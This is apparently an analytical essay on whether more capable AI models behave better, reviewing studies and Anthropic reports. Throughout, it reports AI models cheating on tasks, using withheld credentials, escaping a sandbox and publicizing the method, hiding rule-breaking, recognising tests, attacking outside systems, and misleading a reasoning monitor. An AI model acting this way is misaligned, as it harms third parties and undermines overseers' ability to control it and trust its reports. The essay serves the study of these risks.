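In a hypothetical example, an older model finds a shortcut in 20% of tasks and takes 75% of those it finds, so it cheats in 15% of tasks. A newer model finds one in 80% of tasks but takes only 25% of them, so it cheats in 20%. The newer model is much less willing to cheat, so it has improved in the respect that matters for the correlation claim. But it cheats more often, which is worse for users, who can end up with broken software.

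*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) shows that the difficulty of cheating strongly affects how often models cheat. In one experiment, five models played the word-guessing game Wordle on a computer that also held a file with the solution. The file was placed at six levels of difficulty, from in plain sight to encrypted and buried among many folders, and each model played 30 times at each level. On average, the models cheated steadily less as the file became harder to reach. Two models, Qwen 3.6 and Kimi 2.5, cheated every time when the file was in plain sight and never at any harder level, so both would have looked honest in a test with a well-hidden file. It isn't clear from the experiment whether they looked for the file and failed or never looked.

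The same thing seems to happen in programming. *Countdown-Code* (2026) compared two sets of coding problems and found that every model cheated less on the harder set, probably because successful cheating was also harder there. So if a new model cheats more than an old one on the same tasks, it may be less honest, or it may only be better at finding the file.

### Wrong goals or random mistakes?

We also learn little about the kinds of failure by counting them. A model may consistently pursue something its developers didn't want, or it may behave erratically, without pursuing anything in particular. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure which kind dominates as models become more capable. Their research was part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

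Researchers asked a model the same question many times and split its error into two parts, bias and variance. Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one. Variance is how much its answers scatter around that average.

Error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

An error-incoherence of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 means its mistakes follow no consistent direction. The table shows three imaginary models that each answer one multiple-choice question 30 times. The correct answer is A.

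| Answers in 30 attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0% |
| A 10 times, B 20 times | 0.89 | 0.44 | 1.33 | 33% |
| A 24 times, and B, C and D twice each | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 87% |

In the second row, the average answer is one-third A and two-thirds B, while the correct answer is entirely A. The average is therefore off by two-thirds on both A and B, and the squares of those two errors add up to 0.89. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a related formula based on logarithms instead of squared errors, and they report the same pattern with both. The third model has the highest error-incoherence even though it is by far the most accurate, because the measure describes the make-up of the errors and not their number.

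Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. These models were current in the summer of 2025, and companies have since released much more capable ones. The tasks included the general knowledge test MMLU, graduate-level science questions (GPQA), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions such as whether a model would accept being switched off or retrained. The researchers collected at least 30 answers to nearly every question. For MMLU and GPQA, they took three answers with each of ten different sets of worked examples.

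The clearest result is that, for every model and task, the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, gave a different response almost every time to one question about disconnection. Harder questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate but much less consistent with one another. That comparison controls for question difficulty, but another explanation remains. A long argument may be able to reach more of the possible answers than a short one, in which case the result would reflect the questions more than the models.

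Unlike natural variation in reasoning length, telling models to reason for longer slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4, perhaps because it gave them more chance to correct themselves. Averaging several answers helped more. Hägele and colleagues averaged groups of answers from o4-mini and found that variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. For the third model in the table, averaging eight answers at a time would cut error-incoherence from 87% to about 45%. Averaging works better for questions than for actions, because an agent that has already deleted a database can't average that action with seven others.

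Model size had a less uniform effect. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, both bias and variance fell on MMLU. On easy questions, the remaining errors became more consistent. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster than variance, so the errors became less consistent, though Hägele and colleagues say this trend is noisy. They found a stronger version of this trend in small networks that they trained to imitate a step-by-step method for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. The larger networks learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

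They also report a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, animals, famous humans and organisations by intelligence, and a separate group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. This is evidence about people's opinions, and the survey used "coherence" in a much broader sense than variance divided by error.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody intended. Their example is a system that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

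### Do such errors reveal anything about goals?

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), the online commentator RobertM argues that the experiments do not justify this conclusion. His most important objection is that the measure doesn't distinguish inability from bad intentions. When a small network fails to find the bottom of a curve, its error counts as bias even though the network is just bad at the task and isn't pursuing some other goal. He also considers the findings on size mixed at best. In another family of models, Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose only slightly on the hardest.

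He adds that "incoherence" is a misleading name, because a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent, while an almost flawless one can count as highly incoherent. Hägele and colleagues accepted part of this criticism. They changed the term to "error-incoherence" and made it clearer that it does not measure how consistently a model succeeds.

The measure can also hide the failures that worry people most. A model might do its job properly in 19 out of every 20 runs and sabotage it in the other, always in the same way. With squared errors, its bias² is 0.005 and its variance is 0.095, so its error-incoherence is 95%. Its score would resemble that of the power plant example, even though its failures all served the same purpose. The measure detects a consistent bad goal only if the model acts on it in most runs.

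Sohl-Dickstein, one of the study's co-authors, replied that he expects measurements of this kind to predict the errors of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. He thinks a model with high variance and almost no bias would be much better than the reverse, because any unintended goal would change from one run to the next. He also says that scheming would show up as bias, because the model would consistently bring about an outcome people didn't want. That is true of a model that schemes openly and often, but one that waits for a rare opportunity would look like the saboteur, and one that behaves perfectly during tests would make no errors to measure.

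Most of the tasks also had little to do with goals. A model that repeatedly picks the wrong answer about chemistry probably has a misconception. The questions about being switched off are more relevant, but they measure what a model writes about itself, not what it would do. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they need tasks with a clear correct answer, which limits what they can measure about open-ended or hidden goals. They also believe that none of their tasks had a badly chosen training target. Where the target is wrong, they expect that error to dominate as other errors shrink. Pan and colleagues deliberately created that situation.

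The study therefore provides little evidence about the correlation claim. It is somewhat relevant to the sufficiency claim, because erratic mistakes can do harm even when a model's values are sound. But the larger models made fewer mistakes on any fixed task, so the harm would grow only if people gave them longer or more dangerous tasks.

### Preferences that become more consistent

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) seems to have found the opposite, that larger models are more coherent. The researchers studied 23 models using 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly asked each model which of two events it preferred, swapped the order of the options, and recorded how often it chose each one.

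Preferences that go round in a circle can't all fit on one scale. If someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, no ranking describes their tastes. A model that chose at random would form such a circle in a quarter of all sets of three. Among the largest models, the figure was below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues then gave each event an average value μ and a spread σ and modelled the chance of preferring event x to event y as

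P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

Φ is again the share of a normal distribution below a given point. If x is worth one unit more than y and both spreads are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. This formula predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. When models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest named the option with the highest value more than 60% of the time.

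The two studies conflict less than they first appear to, because they measured different things. Mazeika and colleagues looked for consistent preferences in a model's average choices, mostly using questions with one-letter answers that need no long reasoning. Hägele and colleagues measured how much a model's behavior varied between attempts at the same task, and found the most variation when models reasoned or acted for a long time. A model could have consistent preferences on a questionnaire and still behave erratically during a long task, as many people do.

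A model's preferences can be consistent without being good. Mazeika and colleagues compared GPT-4o's choices about different numbers of people and inferred that it valued one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives, and its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. They note that a model may deny such views if asked directly. The figures come from a curve fitted to many answers about imaginary events, so they are weak evidence of what the model would do in a real emergency.

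Mazeika and colleagues found two trends that point in different directions on the correlation claim. Larger models tended to dislike outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, though some capable models were exceptions. Larger models were also less willing to have their own preferences changed. Instrumental convergence predicts the second trend, but Mazeika and colleagues say their results do not show that current models actively resist such changes.

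Noise could partly explain both trends. Each concerns a correlation between a model's preferences and some feature of the events, and random answers pull correlations towards zero. Suppose a small and a large model share an underlying correlation of −0.6 between how much they value an outcome and how much coercive power it would bring. If three-quarters of the variation in the small model's measured preferences were noise, its measured correlation would be only −0.3. The large model would then look twice as averse to coercion, even though it differed only in answering more consistently. The same could happen with its reluctance to change.

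More coherent preferences matter most to the multiplier claim, because an agent whose choices all serve one ranking will get more of whatever it ranks highly, good or bad. The study supports the claim only indirectly, since Mazeika and colleagues measured stated preferences, not harm.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

A developer's newest model may score higher than its predecessors on tests of ethics and truthfulness. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether such scores measure safety or only general ability. For 26 chat models, they combined the results of 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then correlated it with scores on various safety tests. In the table, a positive number means that more capable models tended to get safer scores.

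| Test | What a safer score reflects | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| BBQ Ambiguous | Not falling back on stereotypes when facts are missing | −0.37 |
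| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating whatever answer the user prefers | −0.67 |

For comparison, students' scores on the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams that test much the same skills, have a correlation of about 0.82. A developer can therefore predict a model's capability from its ETHICS score about as well as a college can predict a student's maths score on one exam from the other. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains in general ability as progress in safety.

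More capable models scored better on tests of knowledge but worse on two tests of behaviour. The models that scored best on ethics knowledge were also the most likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, which challenges the hope that clever machines will be good more directly than any questionnaire finding about human personality. This difference between knowledge and behaviour also helps explain why capable models' moral judgements were closer to those of humans in the studies that Myers and Everett cite. Ren and colleagues warn against assuming which behavioural tests will correlate with capability, and recommend calculating the correlation each time.

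The evidence that more capable models behave worse is limited. With 26 models, a correlation weaker than about 0.4 could easily be due to chance, and the correlations for both bias tests in the table are weaker than that. The correlation for MACHIAVELLI was fairly strong, but scores varied little between models, so the more capable ones were only slightly worse. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. Flattery also takes some skill, because a model has to work out what the user believes in order to agree. A model that became better at inferring users' beliefs, but no more inclined to agree with them, might therefore score worse.

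Training models on people's ratings, a common explanation for flattery, may well contribute to the trend, since people like agreement. But it can't be the whole cause, because Ren and colleagues found almost the same correlation (−0.66) among models that had not yet been trained this way.

### Why comparisons between models mislead

Developers change many things at once when they release a new model. More safety training, for example, could explain the decline in cheating among Anthropic's models in *EvilGenie*. But companies also increasingly train models by rewarding code that passes automatic tests, and if those tests have loopholes, more of this training may teach more cheating. Comparing different sizes of Qwen3 avoids some of these problems, because the models share a basic design and a developer.

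Models that recognize tests pose a harder problem. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. They conclude that reliable testing before release has become harder and that dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Bad behavior could go undetected for the same reason.

Suppose two models both misbehave in 10% of situations they believe are real and never in a test they recognise. The older one recognises one test in ten, so testers record misbehaviour in 9% of cases. The newer one recognises eight in ten, so they record 2%. Testers would report a large improvement, although both models behave identically in real use. Tests could also overstate misbehaviour, if a model cheats more freely because it takes a programming task for a harmless exercise.

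Testers can separate willingness from ability by putting a shortcut in plain sight, as in the easiest version of the Wordle experiment, so that every model can find it. A developer could isolate the effect of safety training by giving models of several sizes the same training and comparing them before and after. Neither step would stop a model from recognising a test, so researchers also need records of what models do in ordinary use. The companies that run the models hold most of those records.

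## Can a better-behaved AI model be more dangerous?

In April 2026, Anthropic published some of those records in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A system card is the report the company issues with a new model. Staff had used versions of the model for about six weeks. Anthropic had decided not to release it to the public, mainly because it was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview to be the best-aligned model it had released, "by a significant margin", but also probably the one that posed the greatest alignment-related risk.

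Anthropic explained this by comparing the model to a mountain guide. A careful, experienced guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because people hire the experienced guide for harder climbs and he can take them to the most remote and dangerous places. These climbs can add more risk than the guide's care removes.

Anthropic gives three reasons why the same holds for AI models. A more capable model can do more harm when it acts on a bad aim or misunderstands a request, especially if it is skilled at cybersecurity. Its work is often harder for ordinary users to follow, so they are less likely to notice a problem in time to stop it. It also needs less help to be useful, so people give it more tools and freedom and check on it less often, which gives it more opportunities to do harm.

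### What improved and what got worse

In Anthropic's tests, attempts to get Mythos Preview to help with misuse succeeded less than half as often as with Claude Opus 4.6, the company's best model until then. Deceptive behaviour also fell by more than half. Much of the evidence comes from an automated audit, in which one AI model ran 2,300 sessions with Mythos Preview, based on about 1,150 scenarios, and another scored Mythos Preview's behaviour.

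Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents during ordinary internal use. For example, when a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation job, it stopped similar jobs belonging to every other user, despite specific warnings to be careful. In a test, a simulated user told it to break out of a closed computer environment and notify the researcher. It did both, then posted details of its method on public websites unprompted. In a few rare cases it tried to hide that it had broken a rule. Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish its tasks by unacceptable means, rather than pursuing a hidden goal.

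Nearly all the incidents, including the most severe, involved earlier versions of Mythos Preview. Anthropic changed the training in response and believes the final version is greatly improved. But the final version must have been in use for less than the six weeks, so it also had less time to misbehave. Anthropic also gives no matching count for Opus 4.6, so the incidents alone can't show whether serious failures became more or less common.

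Anthropic attributed the extra risk to greater capability and the new uses it made possible, not to worse alignment. Even the early versions looked safer than Opus 4.6 on every assessment that measured only the model's behavioral tendencies.

Some of the model's tendencies got worse, however. In one external test, evaluators gave Mythos Preview a record in which it had already begun to sabotage its own safeguards, and it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue. In a competitive simulation run by the testing company Andon Labs, earlier versions of Mythos Preview acted more aggressively than Opus 4.6 when told to pursue only a given goal. A model's average behaviour can improve while its behaviour in unusual situations gets worse, and those situations may account for most of the harm.

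### Fewer failures, more harm

A better-behaved model can be more dangerous if it fails less often but does more harm each time. Suppose an older model does 10,000 tasks, fails badly in one out of every 1,000, and does 1 unit of harm per failure, for a total of 10 units. If a newer model does the same number of tasks and fails half as often, but each failure does five times as much harm, the total is 25 units.

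| Model and use | Tasks | Bad failures | Harm per failure | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 10,000 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Newer model, same use | 10,000 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Newer model, three times the use | 30,000 | 15 | 5 | 75 |
| Newer model that never fails badly | 30,000 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The newer model does two and a half times as much harm with the same use, and seven and a half times as much if people also triple the number of tasks. In general, total harm changes by a factor of

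u × f × h

where u is the change in use, f the change in the failure rate and h the change in harm per failure. The two models are equally dangerous when the product is 1. If each failure does five times as much harm and use stays the same, the failure rate has to fall by 80% just to break even. If use also triples, it has to fall by about 93%.

Several kinds of bad behaviour fell by about half or a little more in Mythos Preview. The model would still be more dangerous overall if the amount of use multiplied by the harm per failure rose by much more than a factor of two. That is plausible for a model that is far more skilled at cybersecurity, but Anthropic publishes no figure for either factor, so its conclusion about the risk is a judgement.

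The last row of the table is the multiplier claim. Mythos Preview supports the claim that capability makes the remaining flaws in a model's values more harmful. It can't show what would happen without such flaws, because Anthropic doesn't say it has a model free of them.

Anthropic's comparison with a mountain guide better fits the claim that good values are not enough, because even the best guide may lose a client to an unforeseeable avalanche, and this will happen more often on harder climbs. But a model that shuts down other people's work after a warning to be careful has not taken reasonable care. Most of Anthropic's evidence likewise concerns models whose values are not yet good enough.

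### Does the danger come from intelligence or from access?

Much of the extra risk depended on people's decisions. Anthropic's staff gave Mythos Preview more freedom because it seemed unusually reliable, but they could have kept the old restrictions. The model would then have been just as intelligent but would have had less power, and its failures would probably have done less harm.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* objects to the mountain guide analogy for a related reason. Climbers choose their mountain, whereas most people affected by AI are more like aeroplane passengers who depend on the engine. The people who decide how much access a model gets are often not the ones who will suffer if it fails, so a company may accept more risk than the people affected would.

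However, capable models can also gain access that nobody gave them, so restrictions on access reduce the danger only while a model is unable or unwilling to get past them. Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes found passwords and other credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, and used them to reach restricted services. During training, the model tried to get around limits on its internet access in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%, or roughly one attempt in five. A less skilled model that tried as often would presumably have failed more.

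A low rate of misbehavior can also be misleading, because a heavily used model may still misbehave many times. Anthropic's monitoring found that when the model was used inside the company, fewer than 0.01% of its responses included attempts to get around restrictions. At just under that rate, a million responses would still include almost 100 attempts.

Researchers could separate the effects of intelligence and access by giving Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview the same tasks, tools and supervision and comparing the damage each does. If Mythos Preview did less damage, its wider access would explain the extra risk, but if it did more, its skill would be dangerous even without that access. Most companies would find a problem with access easier to fix, since they can change permissions in an afternoon.

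### Can tests establish that a model has good values?

This assumes that Mythos Preview really was better behaved, which researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, have given reasons to doubt. Testers look for signs of bad intentions in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. One reason for doubt is that if training rewards or punishes what a model writes there, the model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning without behaving any better.

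Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that models could have learned to keep bad intentions out of their chains of thought. A technical error exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the system that calculated rewards during training. It affected Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research says this significantly reduces its confidence that the reasoning would reveal an intention to misbehave, though it welcomes Anthropic's openness about the mistake. An absence of suspicious reasoning is now less reassuring, although the error doesn't show that the models learned to hide anything.

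Tests also tend to use tasks whose results people can check. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a researcher reports that models' work on very hard tasks is often extremely misleading, though he has not seen them tell direct and obviously intentional lies. He bases this mostly on Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 but expects it to apply to most other AI systems. It is often unclear whether such a result reflects dishonesty or poor work, though the difference may matter little to a user who can't check the answer.

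Anthropic's own account gives further reasons for caution. Tools that examine a model's internal activity suggested that Mythos Preview considered the possibility that it was being tested in about 29% of the sessions in its main set of behavioural tests, usually without writing this down. Anthropic also tested an early version for signs of misalignment for 24 hours before allowing wide internal use. That review missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only during later use. Automated audits have trouble imitating the long sessions on connected computers in which such behaviour occurs, and rare behaviour shows up only over a very large number of sessions.

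In its alignment risk update, Anthropic gave another reason to trust Mythos Preview: people had used earlier models widely without seeing signs of dangerous long-term goals, so a model developed in a similar way probably lacked them too. Anthropic gave this argument less weight than before because Mythos Preview was so much more capable. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* calls the argument weak. It is certainly weakest for models with abilities their predecessors lacked, which are the models that matter most.

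If the tests overstated the improvement, Mythos Preview would be even more dangerous than Anthropic thought, but it would no longer be an example of a better-behaved model doing more harm. In the earlier example, if the failure rate had not really fallen, the same use would cause 50 units of harm instead of 25. The old flaws combined with greater capability would explain the whole increase.

Claude Mythos 5, a later model, provides a stronger reason for doubt. When Anthropic launched it in June 2026, the company reported that it had a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. Within three months, Anthropic had concluded that Mythos 5 was unusually reckless in certain situations.

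### The incidents of summer 2026

The most serious incidents that summer took place during cybersecurity tests. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that some 1,200 agents were supposed to be isolated and that about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. In METR's view, the agents seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

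The attack seems to have required capability, a flawed aim and a faulty setup. The agents had to be able to break in and organise themselves, and the barriers meant to isolate them had to fail. But agents that respected other people's property would not have attacked a company to learn about a scoring system just because the barriers had failed, so their aim was flawed even if nobody had given them a malicious one. That aim resembles the recommendation system's incomplete target.

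On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three breaches by its own models. It later found a fourth, from January, and published an assessment of the breaches in September. In each case, a model was attempting an exercise that involved finding hidden information on a fictional company's computers. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but it did because of a mistake in the setup. The instructions also didn't specify which systems it was allowed to attack.

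| Model | How it treated the evidence | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Kept calling the real internet a simulation | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed |
| An unreleased research model | Checked whether the internet was real but drew the wrong conclusion | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it recognised its mistake |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company but assumed that it was part of the exercise | Copied user data in bulk and deleted records |
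| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon the task |

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models often wrote that they were in a simulation. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model wrote. It now blames the setup and two tendencies in the models, biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in ways that justify carrying on) and recklessness (continuing with a task even when this could cause harm).

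The case against Mythos 5 is the strongest. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the evidence it had received during the incident, one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment in response to about 1% of its actions. Researchers also restarted the model at two points and added evidence that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged more often that it might be real, but its actions hardly changed. Only an explicit statement that it was dealing with the public internet reliably stopped it from uploading the software by its original route.

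Reminders had a similar effect. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 to leave all other systems alone, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time if it took three more steps after the reminder. So the model could follow the rule but tended to return to its plan. This suggests better instructions would have helped but not have been enough.

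For Opus 4.7, confusion about permission mattered more. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Attacking a real company without checking was still reckless. The research model stopped by itself, which seems better, but it carried on in most of the repeated trials. It was about as capable as Mythos 5, so a difference in overall capability can't be the main reason the two treated the evidence differently.

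Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been properly cut off from the internet. That precaution has limits, however. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a separate test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. As in the four exercises, the model was running without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic had not yet assessed this case when it published its September findings.

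Capability was necessary for the breaches, but it didn't determine which models behaved worst. In a simulated version of a similar exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, even though Mythos 5.1 is at least as good as Mythos 5 at cybersecurity, according to its system card. By the earlier formula, Mythos 5.1's failures here would have to be about 2.7 times as harmful as Mythos 5's to cancel out the improvement. The result is promising but uncertain, because the later models took harmful actions only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true.

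Anthropic also tested whether its monitoring systems would have caught the incidents. New monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught them. But a monitor that reviews the model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's claims about a simulation misled the monitor too. This is an example of why capable models are harder to supervise, since their explanations can mislead an observer even if the models have no plan to deceive.

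In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, for instance, and got around restrictions on data that required payment or a special code. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. The effects were minimal, and Anthropic considers the cases much less severe than the earlier breaches. But some came from everyday use inside the company, so the habit of working around obstacles also appears outside tests that ask a model to hack something.

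### Anthropic's changing risk ratings

These incidents led Anthropic to raise its formal rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August 2026. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) had judged that there was a very low, though not fully negligible, risk of Anthropic's models acting by themselves in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic kept the rating at "very low" for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and again for Mythos 5 in June 2026.

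The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic published on 1 September, explains that the incidents had made the company less certain about its models, although it believed its arguments probably still supported a lower rating. The higher rating therefore reflects Anthropic's reduced confidence that it could tell how dangerous the models were, rather than a measured increase in danger.

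Uncertainty alone can raise the expected risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in 10,000. After an unexpected incident, it decides there is a 5% chance that it has misjudged the model and that the true figure is one in 100. The overall chance is now about six in 10,000, even though the company still thinks its original estimate is probably correct.

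Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which announced the new rating, lists several ways the assessment could be wrong. Models might recognise tests more often than the company believes, and their capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as they grow. A sudden change would be especially dangerous because a company would have given the model access based on how earlier models behaved.

Anthropic kept its risk rating at "low" for Claude Opus 5.5 in late September. It did the same for Claude Mythos 5.2, which it launched on 9 November, according to Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with that rating but complains that Anthropic still makes such decisions on "vibes" after gathering a lot of data. The labels are also too broad to show whether the risk has changed within a category.

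Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has since delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to meet a higher standard before training began.

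## Should AI safety limit capability or improve values?

Anthropic's delay combines two approaches to safety. Starting training later slows the growth of capability, and moving staff to safety work may give later models better values. How much weight each deserves depends on why intelligence is dangerous. If it is dangerous regardless of an agent's values, people would have to limit capability or the power it brings. If it only increases the harm from flawed values, better values would be enough, provided developers can produce them and tell when they have succeeded.

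Few people in the policy debate rely on the sufficiency claim. Most accept that flawed values are a large part of the danger. They disagree about whether anyone can fix those values, how long it would take and how we would know it had worked.

### Halt, slow down, train better values or limit access

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want an international halt to the development of more capable AI because developers train AI systems without understanding what goals the training produces. A system might therefore behave well while it is weak and pursue something quite different once it is powerful, and they believe nobody would survive to learn from the mistake. They don't claim that every possible superintelligent machine would be hostile.

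In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for slowing AI development, not stopping it. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks of stronger ones. He gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI now helps to build its own successors, which has made progress much faster since about the summer. The second is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He believes a group of agents with similar misalignment but greater capability could have caused a catastrophe. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take control of computers across the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

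This applies the multiplier claim to policy, and the earlier formula for total harm shows what Amodei hopes to gain. Suppose use stays the same and safety research halves the rate of bad failures every year. If the harm per failure grows eightfold each year, total harm quadruples each year. If companies slow that growth to a doubling, total harm stays level. But if safety research has no effect on the failure rate, total harm still doubles every year, and slowing down only postpones the disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares expect roughly this outcome.

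Under Amodei's plan, each leading company would first give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to admit evaluators too. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back China.

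*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast AI could improve itself. Amodei still considers a halt neither possible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, people would lose great benefits, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes companies can build AI safely or how Anthropic would discover that it was wrong. He adds that the evaluators don't yet have the full access that companies promised, partly because companies want to protect their trade secrets.

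Another approach is to rely mainly on training good values. These could work in situations that no rule covers and no one is watching, and they would leave people free to use everything else the model can do. Friederich's proposal for AI that can refuse its operators' orders depends heavily on this approach, because the system's own values would have to restrain it. Anthropic relies on values in part. It trains Claude with a "constitution" that describes the character it wants the model to have, but it also uses classifiers, monitoring and restrictions on access. Scientist AI, the proposed system with no goals of its own, is meant to keep the benefits of intelligence without having to solve the problem of instilling good values.

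Narayanan and Kapoor would limit what AI systems can access and strengthen society's defences. They doubt that good values in a model can prevent misuse, because a harmful request may look harmless. A model that writes a persuasive email can't tell whether the user will send it to customers or to fraud victims, but an email filter or a bank may catch the fraud later. They also oppose restricting advanced AI to a few people or organisations, because that would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on a few barriers. Their approach suits dangers that grow slowly enough for banks, hospitals and governments to adapt. It is weaker against a system that can get past its restrictions, as early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes did.

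### Why companies set thresholds by capability

Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated documents in 2025 explaining how they planned to manage the risks of more capable models. They usually name a dangerous capability, test new models for it, and require stronger safeguards once a model has it. This partly answers what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Acting too early may commit governments and companies to measures that don't work, but waiting for proof may leave people unprotected. By setting such a threshold, a company can decide in advance what it will do and act only once it has the evidence.

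Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for cybersecurity, the higher of which is called Critical. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a general goal. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development, whatever its plans for release. The framework also calls for OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. Safeguards that begin only at release would come too late for some dangers, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing.

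Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy similarly requires more safeguards as models reach certain levels of capability and risk, Outlook India reports. A company can add safeguards without proof that a model has reached such a level, as Anthropic did as a precaution with Claude Opus 4.

Companies use capability for these thresholds mainly because they can test it before any harm occurs. One successful attack in a closed test proves that a model can carry out that attack, but good behaviour in a test doesn't prove that the model will behave well next time. If a model behaves well in 3,000 independent tests, testers can be 95% confident only that it misbehaves less than about once in 1,000 attempts. That rate would still allow up to about 1,000 failures in a million real uses. The estimate also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, which is doubtful for models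 that recognise tests.

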